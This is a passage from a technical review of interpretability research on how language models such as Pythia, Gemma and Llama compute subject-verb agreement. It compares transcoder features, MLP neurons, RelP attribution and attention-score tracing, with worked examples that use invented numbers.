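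The same approach could show which features make a head at "cabinet" attend to "keys". Solinsky and Pakhomov tried and failed to explain this kind of attention with autoencoder features, but they looked for features inside the head's query vectors. Hanna and Ameisen instead changed MLP features and measured the effect on attention. Rhyme may be an easier case than agreement, since the end of a line is easy to locate, whereas a subject can be almost anywhere before its verb.

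### Graphs of other grammatical dependencies

Hanna and colleagues open their paper on circuit-tracer with a transcoder graph of agreement with an earlier subject. It traces Gemma-2-2B's prediction after "The keys on the cabinet". They group the graph's features under labels and show one that seems to respond to the ends of plural noun subjects. If that description is right, the feature resembles those that Marks and colleagues found in the same model with autoencoders. Those features track the number of a phrase's main noun until the phrase ends. Hanna and colleagues use their graph only as an illustration, and they do not compare it with a graph for "The key on the cabinets" or test any of its features by intervention.

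Visitors to Neuronpedia may have made other graphs of agreement. The site had produced more than 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey and colleagues wrote their 2025 report. A graph for one sentence is weak evidence until someone has interpreted its features and tested them. Lindsey and colleagues compare such a graph to a record of a single run of a program, because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general.

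Lindsey and colleagues describe work by Hanna and Mueller, who used transcoders to study how Llama-3.2-1B identifies the subject of a clause in fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Here "the file" is the object of "changed" if the sentence continues "he was arrested", but the subject of a new clause if it continues "was discarded". The transcoder circuits contained features for the end of a clause and for the subject of a sentence, and changing the end-of-clause features changed the continuation. An agreement circuit needs similar information to distinguish the subject from other nouns, but these experiments did not test verb forms.

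The most extensive work with CLTs in several languages looks at function words. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and a CLT for each model. They gave every feature a multilingual score based on

H = −Σ_l p_l · log p_l

where p_l is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all five.

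Scores were highest in the middle layers of the 12-layer models, where graphs for content words in different languages shared many features. Graphs for determiners and prepositions remained largely language-specific. The examples include "It was a piece", to be completed with "of", and "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), to be completed with "de". Neither tests agreement, because the model does not have to choose between forms of the same word. The results suggest that agreement might also rely on language-specific circuits, but Harrasse and colleagues cite work by Brinkmann and colleagues that found grammatical features shared across languages. Both could be true if a shared feature for "plural" feeds different circuits in each language.

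Their study also points to a practical difficulty in tracing agreement in richly inflected languages. The tokenizer often splits Arabic words in places that do not match their grammatical parts. The researchers found that 89% of the resulting fragments carried no meaning, compared with 58% in English. An attribution graph explains the choice of one next token, so researchers may not be able to treat agreement as a choice between two tokens, such as "is" and "are", when the agreeing ending comes later in the word or spans several fragments.

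For some other dependencies, researchers have located the relevant parts of a model without using learned features. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) patched attention heads and MLP blocks to study filler–gap dependencies. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", for instance, "who" is the object of "liked", so "her" cannot follow the verb. In Pythia-1B, a few heads in the middle layers carried this information, and they were largely the same in all seven constructions tested. The researchers found no comparable shared mechanism for negative polarity items, which are words like "any" that need a context such as a negation or a question.

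Patching whole blocks shows where the information travels, but not which features represent it. Transcoders could help identify those features. Kumon and Yanaka also studied Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and circuit-tracer has transcoders for that family.

| Dependency on an earlier word | Example | Transcoder or CLT graphs | Work with other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and subject, across a prepositional phrase | The keys on the cabinet are | One illustration, without interventions | Autoencoder circuits |
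| Verb and subject, across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like does | No published study known | Autoencoder circuits |
| Reflexive pronoun and antecedent | The boys saw themselves | No published study known | Groups of units selected for grammar |
| Filler and gap | The man knows who the teacher liked | No published study known | Attention heads and MLP blocks |
| Negative polarity item and its context | No student has liked any | No published study known | Attention heads and MLP blocks |

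There also seems to be no published transcoder study of gender agreement with an earlier noun, as in Spanish "La casa es blanca" ("The house is white"). For subject–verb agreement, the most important gap is the missing work on relative clauses. In "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to keep track of the number of "athlete" while it processes a second subject and its verb. A study of that construction would need attribution graphs for singular and plural subjects, and interventions on the features that carry number to the final verb.

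## The case for tracing agreement in neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, its features leave part of each MLP output unexplained, and for many models nobody has published one. The model's own neurons have none of these drawbacks. Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because they believed single neurons are hard to interpret and features are spread over many of them. Neuron circuits for agreement also looked far too large, since Marks and colleagues needed many times more neurons than autoencoder features to explain half the behaviour. Two studies from 2026 found much smaller neuron circuits, including one with only 18 neurons and an attention head.

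### Measuring neurons before the output projection

Arora and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison measured the wrong quantity. In an MLP layer, a matrix called the output projection combines the neurons' activations into the numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies treated each of these output numbers as a neuron, although each one mixes contributions from every activation in the layer. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning useful information with single neurons during training. The output projection does not favor such alignment with single output numbers.

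To test the idea, Arora and colleagues ran Marks and colleagues' agreement benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four templates, they scored nodes on 300 prompt pairs with integrated gradients, kept the highest-scoring nodes, and mean-ablated the rest on 40 new pairs. Circuits made of activations were about a hundred times smaller than equally good circuits made of output numbers, but somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features from the public collection Llama Scope.

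The attribution scores suggest why the activations do better. A few activations have very high scores, so a small circuit can include most of the total effect. The high-scoring activations are also spread fairly evenly over the model's depth, whereas the high-scoring output numbers are nearly all in the last two layers.

### How RelP scores a neuron

A different attribution method, relevance patching (RelP), closed the remaining gap. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed RelP as a correction to plain gradients. They took it from an older technique for explaining neural networks, which divides the output among a network's components so that the shares add up to the total. Arora and colleagues developed a version at the same time and were the first to apply RelP to individual MLP neurons.

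1. Run the model on a prompt and on its partner, and record every neuron's activation on both.
2. Start a backward pass from m, the logit difference on the original prompt. During this pass, treat all attention weights and normalisation factors as constants.
3. Treat each activation function as multiplication by a constant. Pythia's function, GELU, multiplies a neuron's input z by a factor Φ(z) between 0 and 1, and RelP holds this factor at its recorded value.
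4. Multiply the resulting gradient by the difference between the two activations.

In symbols, a neuron with activation a has the score

score = (a_original − a_partner) · ∂m/∂a

where the gradient comes from the simplified backward pass.

The third step can change the sign of a gradient. If a neuron's input is −1, Φ is about 0.16 and the neuron's activation is −0.16. GELU slopes slightly downwards at this point, so the true gradient is about −0.08. This gradient correctly predicts the effect of a very small change in the input, but it would misrepresent where the activation of −0.16 came from. RelP uses 0.16, the ratio of output to input, so the contributions of everything that fed into the neuron add up to its activation (leaving aside constants).

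Llama and most other recent models need one more rule because their MLP layers are gated. A gated neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and multiplies what they read from the stream x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) · (u · x)

Like GELU, SiLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. With this factor held constant at s, the activation is s · (g · x) · (u · x). For example, if s is 0.88, g · x is 2 and u · x is 3, the activation is 5.28. RelP would count this activation twice if it attributed the full 5.28 to the inputs through g and another 5.28 to the inputs through u, so it halves the gradient at the multiplication.

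Most of this is the same simplification that attribution graphs use.

| Part of the model | Attribution graph | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Held at recorded values | Held at recorded values |
| Normalisation factors | Held at recorded values | Held at recorded values |
| MLP layers | Transcoder features plus error terms | The original neurons, with part of each activation function held constant |

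RelP therefore explains attention patterns no better than an attribution graph does. But it needs no error nodes, because the neurons produce the MLP output exactly. RelP makes these simplifications only while it computes scores, and Arora and colleagues then tested their circuits by ablation in the unmodified model.

### Results on the agreement benchmark

With RelP, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness scores, averaged over the four templates. RelP takes one backward pass, while the integrated gradients in this experiment took ten. RelP only slightly improved the scores for autoencoder features on MLP outputs, and it didn't improve the scores for those on the residual stream. The neuron circuits include only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running normally when the researchers ablate the other neurons. The model therefore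 needs its attention heads in addition to the 200 or so neurons.

RelP alone probably would not have produced this result. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it on Pythia-70M but followed Marks and colleagues' procedure for the neurons. RelP improved their neuron circuits somewhat, but explaining half of the behaviour still took roughly 1,500 neurons. Although the models also differ, the hundredfold gain within Llama suggests that the choice of where to measure matters most.

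Neurons did even better without minimal pairs. When Arora and colleagues repeated the selection using only the original prompts and set each a_partner to zero, neuron activations gave considerably smaller circuits than any other kind of node, including autoencoder features. The result matters because most real text does not come in pairs that differ by one word.

The main findings also hold in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Measuring before the output projection again made circuits about a hundred times smaller in the 2B model, and considerably smaller in the 9B model. Arora and colleagues describe Gemma's neurons as competitive with autoencoder features, a weaker claim than they make for Llama. In the 2B model, autoencoders with about 65,000 features did not give noticeably smaller circuits than those with 16,000, so dictionary size does not explain why neurons were competitive.

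All these comparisons are with autoencoders. Arora and colleagues did not test transcoders or cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on the agreement benchmark, so their results do not show that neurons give smaller agreement circuits than transcoder features. They did repeat several case studies that others had done with CLTs. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the CLT features, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's answer. Neurons can therefore support a similar account, but a person chose the 23 neurons after seeing the CLT result.

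Arora and colleagues also tested the edges between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for agreement, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness score above 0.8. They got the best edge scores by blocking gradients at all MLP layers between the two neurons, which leaves only the direct effect, as in an attribution graph. A diagram with 100,000 edges is too large to read, so a circuit with few nodes may still be hard to understand.

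### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Yao and colleagues set out to find a circuit small enough to describe neuron by neuron. They used prompts like "The guard near the doctors", with 400 minimal pairs for finding the circuit in Pythia-1b and another 192 for testing it. Their two measures are based on G, the average log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. For a set of components C,

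necessity = (G − G with C mean-ablated) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with C patched from the partner prompt) / (G − G on the partner prompt)

The same pair of verbs appears in every term, so G is +3.48 on the original prompts and −3.48 on their partners. Ablating the layer-13 attention head discussed earlier reduced G to 1.15, and patching it reduced G to −1.25. The head's necessity is therefore 2.33 / 3.48, or 67%, and its sufficiency is 4.73 / 6.96, or 68%. Unlike the faithfulness score, sufficiency is measured with the rest of the model running normally, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for the 200 neurons in Llama.

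The final circuit contains this head, which Yao and colleagues call L13 H7, and 18 neurons.

| Components | Position | Layers | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten neurons | Subject | 1 to 12 | Detect plural nouns |
| L13 H7 | Last word of the prompt | 13 | Brings in the subject's number |
| Three neurons | Last word of the prompt | 14 | Favour the correct verb form |
| Five neurons | Last word of the prompt | 14 and 15 | Oppose the correct verb form |

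Across 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns, each preceded by "The", the ten neurons in the first group were strongly active on the plural forms and close to zero on the singular ones. One neuron in layer 9 had an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that were not nouns. This agrees with Solinsky and Pakhomov's finding that Pythia-70M marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. At the last word, however, the model also has neurons for the singular. One layer-14 neuron promotes "are", "were" and "have" after plural subjects, and another promotes "is", "was" and "has" after singular ones.

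The five opposing neurons are harder to explain. They respond to the subject's number but push towards the wrong verb, and mean-ablating all five increased the model's preference for the correct verb by about 25%. Yao and colleagues kept them in the circuit anyway because they wanted to describe the model's mechanism.

The whole circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. A larger set, made up of the head and every MLP neuron in the same range of layers and positions, has about 6,000 times as many neurons but scored only slightly higher, at 83% and 88%. When the researchers left the circuit alone and replaced the activations of the other neurons in that range with those from sentences of the opposite number, the model's preference for the correct verb hardly changed.

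The procedure involved considerable judgement. RelP supplied most of the 21 candidate neurons, but Yao and colleagues added a few by hand and then removed three that made little difference. They do not claim that the circuit is minimal or complete. It omits a weaker attention head in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition, from which L13 H7 also reads. It also omits the first MLP layer (layer 0), because ablating that layer damaged the model's predictions in general. They suspect that this layer detects whether the noun is plural and that their circuit only passes the information on.

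### Tests on other sentences

The circuit came entirely from sentences with a prepositional phrase, so other constructions are a good test of whether it handles agreement in general. Yao and colleagues tested it on three more templates and on 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They wrote the partners for the WikiText sentences by hand.

| Prompts | Necessity | Sufficiency |
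|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText sentences | 73% | 82% |

The third row is closest to the construction that nobody seems to have traced with transcoders. Sufficiency also stayed above 80% with 13 new subject nouns, 36 new pairs of verbs, or extra adjectives before either noun. It fell to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The plural detectors and the head might still work in such sentences while other neurons choose the verb, but the researchers did not test this.

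In another test, they took the circuit's activations from one construction and inserted them into a different construction whose subject had the opposite number. Activations from the relative-clause prompts worked well in every construction, with a sufficiency of at least 82%. Those from the simple prompts were less effective in longer sentences, with a sufficiency of 53% to 59%. A circuit can therefore matter in two constructions even if its activations are not interchangeable between them.

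### A one-dimensional channel

L13 H7 computes a vector of 256 numbers at the last word, and nearly all of its effect on agreement depends on one direction in that space. Yao and colleagues found the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction v so that patching along it changes the model's answer. If x is the head's vector on the original prompt and x′ is its vector on the partner, the patched vector is

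x + ((x′ − x) · v) · v

where v has length 1. This replaces the part of x that lies along v and leaves the other 255 dimensions unchanged.

On the test prompts, patching along v had a sufficiency of 71%, slightly higher than the 68% for the whole head. Patching the other 255 dimensions gave −3%, which means it made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. Mean ablation gave similar results. DAS looks for a direction that changes the answer, so it should have some success on the training prompts. The results on separate test prompts and the near-zero effect of the other dimensions are better evidence that the head carries number along v.

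This direction is neither a neuron nor a feature from a sparse dictionary. The circuit therefore combines MLP neurons with a separately trained description of the attention head.

### How the circuit changed during training

Neurons are particularly convenient for studying a model during training, because a dictionary trained on one checkpoint may not suit the next. Yao and colleagues scored all of Pythia-1b's MLP neurons at one position on 400 prompts in about 40 seconds on a single GPU. They scored neurons this way at several checkpoints of Pythia-1b and of ten versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds.

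All these models learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, but their circuits kept changing long after that. The researchers counted the neurons needed at the subject to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1b, the number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000 and 31 at the end. In eight of the ten smaller models, it started between 345 and 766 and ended between 6 and 58. The other two had sudden increases in training loss, and their circuits grew again at the same time. One of them still needed 255 neurons at the end.

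The most important attention heads changed too. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1b carried most of the number information, and L13 H7 did almost nothing. By step 18,000, L13 H7 had become the most important head. Many of the same neurons were still involved, but their effects now reached the verb through L13 H7. The most important head also changed in six of the ten smaller models.

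Arora and colleagues wonder whether neurons have become more useful because newer architectures favour sparse MLP activations. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that training length may also matter. Either factor could mean that conclusions about one model's neurons do not apply to another's, even when both models choose the correct verb form.

### Neurons also have fixed connections

A transcoder feature's connection to a later feature has a part that comes from weights alone, but this is equally true of neurons. In an ungated model such as Pythia, take a neuron a and another neuron b in a later layer at the same position. Let h_a be the activation of a, o_a its output vector and w_b the input vector of b. Neuron a adds h_a · o_a to the residual stream, so, leaving normalisation aside,

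contribution of a to the input of b = h_a · (o_a · w_b)

The product o_a · w_b is the same on every prompt. The formula is identical to the one for transcoders, with the neuron's output vector in place of the decoder vector and the later neuron's input vector in place of the encoder vector. If a is at position s, b is at position t and an attention head connects them, the contribution is

A_ts · h_a · (w_b · W_OV · o_a)

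where A_ts is the attention weight and the product in brackets is again fixed.

For the Pythia-1b circuit, a researcher could therefore calculate the 80 fixed weights that connect each of the ten plural detectors to each of the eight neurons at the last word through L13 H7. If all the information about grammatical number passes along the single direction v, each weight is the product of how strongly the detector writes to v and how strongly the later neuron reads from it, so 18 values would be enough to determine all 80. Yao and colleagues do not report these weights, but anyone could compute them from the public model.

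The connections in autoencoder circuits varied from prompt to prompt because they ran through neurons that were not nodes in the circuit. When neurons are the nodes, the nonlinearity lies inside each node, as it does in a transcoder feature. But if neuron a affects neuron b through a third neuron c, the path's weight includes c's factor Φ, which can take any value between 0 and 1. A transcoder feature with ReLU is either off or passes its input on unchanged, so a path through it has a fixed weight whenever the feature is active. Fewer transcoder features than neurons are active at once, so there are also fewer paths to list.

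Gating makes a larger difference. The later neuron b now has two input vectors, g_b and u_b, so there are two fixed products, o_a · g_b and o_a · u_b. With the SiLU factor held at s, a small increase in the activation of a changes the activation of b at the rate

s · [(o_a · g_b)(u_b · x) + (o_a · u_b)(g_b · x)]

Suppose o_a · g_b is 0.5 and o_a · u_b is 0. Then a increases the activation of b on a prompt where u_b · x is 3, and reduces it by the same amount on a prompt where u_b · x is −3. The two fixed products still show what b reads from a, but they no longer determine even the direction of the effect.

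A transcoder trained on a gated layer has one encoder vector for each feature, so each connection has a fixed weight. Fixed weights are therefore a reason to prefer transcoders in Llama, but not in Pythia or GPT-2. The transcoder gets these fixed weights by approximating the gated layer with a simpler function.

### Labels and fine distinctions

Small circuits are of little use if nobody can say what their nodes do, and supporters of transcoders can reply that features are easier to label than neurons. Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions of neurons. For each neuron, one language model had written 20 candidates and another had chosen the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. In their circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", a layer-17 neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its automatic description begins "words indicating qualities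 or categories". The researchers recognised its role only after reading the texts that activated it most.

Some neurons also have more than one role. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive, so each neuron needs two descriptions. A layer-19 neuron in the same circuit is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. The ten plural detectors in Pythia-1b seem more specialized, but Yao and colleagues compared them only on nouns and 144 other words, each directly after "The", so they could still respond to something unrelated in other contexts.

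Transcoder features have their own labelling problems, and some closely match single neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found. But a transcoder can make finer distinctions because it can have many more features than the layer has neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders for GPT-2 small had eight times as many. Arora and colleagues, who used neurons for their capital-city circuit, found none specific to Dallas. The two neurons in their "Dallas" group respond mainly to Houston and to various places in Texas, and one of the neurons that promote "Austin" responds to words ending in "un".

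English verb agreement may be unusually easy to trace in neurons because it depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural. A transcoder's larger set of features is more likely to help with choosing between "a" and "an" before "accountant", which requires information about one noun among thousands. Even for agreement, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily. They propose improving the automatic descriptions of neurons and grouping the neurons, much as researchers group transcoder features into supernodes.

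## Whether the subject-to-verb connection is the same on every input

Transcoder features and neurons both have fixed connections to later units at the same position. Agreement needs a connection between different positions, which has to pass through an attention head. The strength of that connection is a fixed weight multiplied by the earlier feature's activation and the head's attention weight, both of which change with the prompt. When a sentence contains two nouns, the attention weights can determine which one the verb agrees with.

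### Two nouns and one attention head

The following example uses invented numbers for "The keys to the cabinet". A "plural noun" feature is active at "keys" and a "singular noun" feature at "cabinet". One attention head carries information from both nouns to the last word of the prompt, "cabinet". It can include information from "cabinet" because a head can attend to the position it writes to. The head's output at that position is the input to a later "plural verb" feature. If this input is positive, the feature becomes active and the model writes "are". Otherwise the model writes "is", its default. The fixed weight between each noun feature and the verb feature combines the noun feature's decoder vector, the head's OV matrix and the verb feature's encoder vector.

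| Quantity | Attention mainly on "keys" | Attention mainly on "cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "plural noun" at "keys" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fixed weight from "plural noun" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention weight on "keys" | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Contribution from "keys" | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Activation of "singular noun" at "cabinet" | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fixed weight from "singular noun" | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Attention weight on "cabinet" | 0.2 | 0.7 |
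| Contribution from "cabinet" | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| Input to "plural verb" | 0.58 | −0.22 |
| Verb | are | is |

The remaining 0.1 of the attention goes to words that have no grammatical number. Only the attention weights differ between the two columns, but the verb changes. If the two nouns always share 0.9 of the attention, the verb changes when the weight on "keys" falls below about 0.34.

Many models seem to lack a feature for the singular, but the example also works without one. If the later feature instead has a constant of −0.4 to represent the singular default, the model still writes "are" in the first case, where the feature's input is now 0.30, and "is" in the second, where it is −0.20.

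The fixed weights therefore show what the head copies. Any plural noun makes a plural verb more likely, and the attention weights determine which noun counts as the subject.

This division is less clear if the features record more than number. At "cabinet", the model has already processed "to the", so it could mark this noun as part of a prepositional phrase and keep its number from affecting the verb. The head could then spread its attention over both nouns and still produce "are". But the model would need attention in an earlier layer to bring "to the" into its representation of "cabinet", so the choice between the nouns would still depend on attention.

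### What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph for the first column would contain an edge of 0.70 from "keys" and one of −0.12 from "cabinet". Because the graph holds the attention weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.2, it shows that the grammatical number came mostly from "keys", but not why the head attended there. If the model made an error, as in the second column, the graph would show a strong edge from the attractor, but not why that edge is strong.

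Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not the main part of the computation, but they found many other prompts for which their graphs were "essentially useless" because they don't show why the model attends to a particular word. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from the first "Sally" to the prediction. It doesn't show the more interesting step, in which the model attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt".

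A word can also matter without a strong edge. In the graph for completing the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affected where the model attended. The word "to" in "The keys to the cabinet" could have a similar role, since it carries no number but signals that "cabinet" is not the subject.

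*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* tested a two-layer model on artificial sentences with up to three nouns between the subject and the verb, each randomly singular or plural. The model was right 99.2% to 99.4% of the time, regardless of the number of intervening nouns. In most training runs, it reached this accuracy through a single attention link to the subject. A graph with frozen attention would take that link as given, so it would not explain how the model chooses the link, which is nearly the whole task.

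### A number signal shared by English and Spanish

The copied information seems to be more stable than the choice of noun. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied Gemma 2B, an 18-layer model that preceded Gemma-2-2B. Their English prompts were like "The executive that embarrassed the manager", which should continue with "has", and each had a partner with a plural subject. They patched the output of every attention head at the last word and measured the effect on the logit difference. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect. (It has the same label as the main head in pythia-1b, but this is a coincidence.)

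They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to this head's outputs. The first direction clearly separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones. Several neurons in later steps received input from the head. The most influential one, in the same layer's MLP block, received positive input from the head after plural subjects and negative input after singular ones. This neuron promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is" and "was" when it is negative.

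The same head was also the most important for Spanish sentences such as "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer"). To test whether the two languages share a signal, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction they had found in 50 English examples and changed the head's output on Spanish prompts:

new output = old output ± α · d

Here d is the English direction with length 1, and α scales it to the length of the head's usual output. Adding d made the model prefer plural Spanish verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it made the model prefer singular verbs after plural subjects. The most likely next words other than verbs mostly stayed the same, so the change did not simply disrupt the model.

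This is good evidence that the head writes number in the same form in both languages. It does not show that the head finds the subject in the same way, because the intervention adds number directly to the head's output and bypasses attention. All the sentences also have the same structure, with a relative clause after the subject. In the Spanish pairs, the article and the verb inside the clause change along with the noun ("El ingeniero que ayudó" becomes "Los ingenieros que ayudaron"), so the head could pick up number from any of these words.

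The layer-13 head attended across the whole context, while a less important head in layer 17 focused on the subject noun. In the patching experiments, the word "that" and the verb after it received information about the subject in the middle layers. The layer-13 head may therefore read the subject's number from those words, in which case earlier heads selected the subject from among the nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar relay in Pythia-70M, where number can reach the verb through the word right after the subject.

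*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares languages more systematically. It patches each attention head in turn, records how much the correct verb's score rises, and correlates the resulting maps for each pair of languages. A high correlation would mean that the same heads matter in both languages. But the maps don't show which words those heads attend to, or why.

### Global weights and interference

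A description of agreement that holds for every prompt would have to start from the weights rather than from a sentence. Ameisen and colleagues call connections of this kind global weights. For two features at the same position in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the fixed weight from s to t is

V_st = e_t · Σ_ℓ v_s^ℓ

where the sum covers every layer that s writes to before t reads the stream.

Many of these weights have no effect on the model's behaviour. As with per-layer transcoders, two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. In their 18-layer model, many of the features most strongly connected to a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games.

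One remedy is to restrict the analysis to a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 addition problems and kept only the CLT features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promoted features for sums that end in 5. Researchers could use a large set of template sentences to do the same for agreement. The weights would still not depend on the input, but the choice of sentences would determine which features appear in the circuit.

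### Correcting the weights with co-activation

The other remedy uses data on which features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues define target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) as

TWERA_st = (E[f_s · f_t] / E[f_t]) · V_st

where E is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of s, with more weight given to places where t is strongly active. If the two features are never active together, the fraction is zero and the connection disappears. A simpler version, also computed by Dunefsky and colleagues, averages f_s over all the text but counts it as zero wherever t is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues prefer to weight by the activation of t because weak activations often have unclear meanings.

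In this invented example, four earlier features connect to a "plural subject" feature.

| Earlier feature | Fixed weight V | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plural noun" | 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| "Chess opening", never active with the target | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| "English text", active almost everywhere | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 |
| "Singular subject", which suppresses the target | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |

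The correction works for the first two features, keeping the meaningful connection and removing the one caused by interference, even though the latter's weight is three times as large. But it also makes the connection from "English text" look important, although its fixed weight is close to zero. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in practice, where many extremely small weights had high TWERA values. The last row shows a different problem. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two never occur together, so TWERA removes a connection that does affect the model.

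TWERA also depends partly on the input data. Its weights are the same for every sentence, but averaging over a different body of text would change them and could change which connections look strongest. Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoid averages by keeping only unusually large weights. Many of these connections also appeared in attribution graphs for relevant prompts, but a large weight caused by interference would still pass a threshold based on weights alone.

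For agreement, the more serious problem is that TWERA covers only connections at a single position. Ameisen and colleagues suggest calculating a separate fixed weight through each attention head, but point out that this would be useful only if researchers understood what determines where the heads attend. These weights would also leave out routes through several heads in a row. Averaging the attention weights over ordinary text would not solve the problem, because sentences with attractors are uncommon and the average would mostly describe sentences in which agreeing with the nearest noun gives the right answer.

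### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, address the missing part by explaining attention scores in terms of features. Before a head turns its scores into attention weights, the score that position t gives to position s is the product of the two residual streams and a fixed matrix W_QK. If sparse autoencoders decompose both streams into features, the score becomes

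score(t, s) = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(x_t) · f_j(x_s) · (v_i · W_QK · v_j) + remaining terms

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at t, on the query side, with one at s, on the key side. As with the copied information, the term consists of activations that vary with the input and a weight that comes from the model's parameters. The remaining terms come from constants and reconstruction errors.

This can explain the attention weights in the earlier example, again with invented numbers. Suppose "cabinet" has a query-side feature for "a verb comes next" with an activation of 2.0. Both nouns have a key-side "noun" feature with an activation of 1.0, and the fixed weight between these two features is 0.5, so each noun's score rises by 1.0. "Keys" also has a "main noun" feature with an activation of 1.25 and the same fixed weight, which adds 1.25 to its score. The scores are then 2.25 for "keys" and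 1.0 for "cabinet".

The head converts scores to attention weights with the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score. "Keys" therefore gets e^1.25, or about 3.5, times as much attention as "cabinet", which is the ratio of 0.7 to 0.2 in the first column. If the "main noun" feature were active at "cabinet" instead, the two weights would swap and the model would write "is". A general account of agreement is therefore possible in principle. It would identify the features that mark a subject, the features that mark a position where a verb comes next, and the fixed weights that link them.

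However, such an account is harder to find than it appears from the formula, because the attention weight on "keys" depends on the scores of all the other words as well. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs for each word but have no automatic way to find the ones that stopped the head from attending elsewhere. There are also many more pairs than features.

Pythia, Gemma and Llama use rotary position embeddings, which rotate parts of the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on their position in the text. In these models, the weight between two features is therefore fixed only for a given number of tokens between them. The same pair could have different weights in "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the old wooden cabinet".

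Two transcoder features in distant layers may be connected through a huge number of sequences of attention heads. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues use autoencoder features at every layer, so that no edge runs through a chain of heads in different layers. Several heads in one layer can still carry the same edge, and the researchers calculate how much each contributes. But without transcoders, the connections through MLP layers are no longer linear, and they may hold only for the prompt in question. The researchers also tried adding features for attention outputs to a transcoder graph, which would keep the fixed weights, but the reconstruction errors were larger.

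### What attention tracing has found

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads responded to two kinds of key-side feature, one for names in general and one for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the second kind at "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The features stayed available for copying. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead, so these features affected the prediction by directing attention.

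Another example shows why it matters which head carries an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from similar features at "banana". One group of heads carries this connection when the colour fits the fruit, and another group carries it when the colour does not. When the researchers replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to the attention scores, the first group stopped attending to "banana", the second group started to, and the answer changed to "No". An ordinary attribution graph would not show this change of heads because it sums each edge over all of them. It could miss a similar difference in agreement if separate heads link the same two features in different constructions.

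None of these examples concerns grammar. Solinsky and Pakhomov made the closest attempt for agreement. They expected the query vector at the last word and the key vector at the subject to share a feature for "subject of the verb", which would raise the attention score and carry the subject's number to the last word. They did not find this feature, perhaps because they trained each dictionary on the small query and key vectors of a single head. Kamath and colleagues instead use features of the whole residual stream. No published study seems to apply this approach to subject–verb agreement.

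### Attention heads outside a single task

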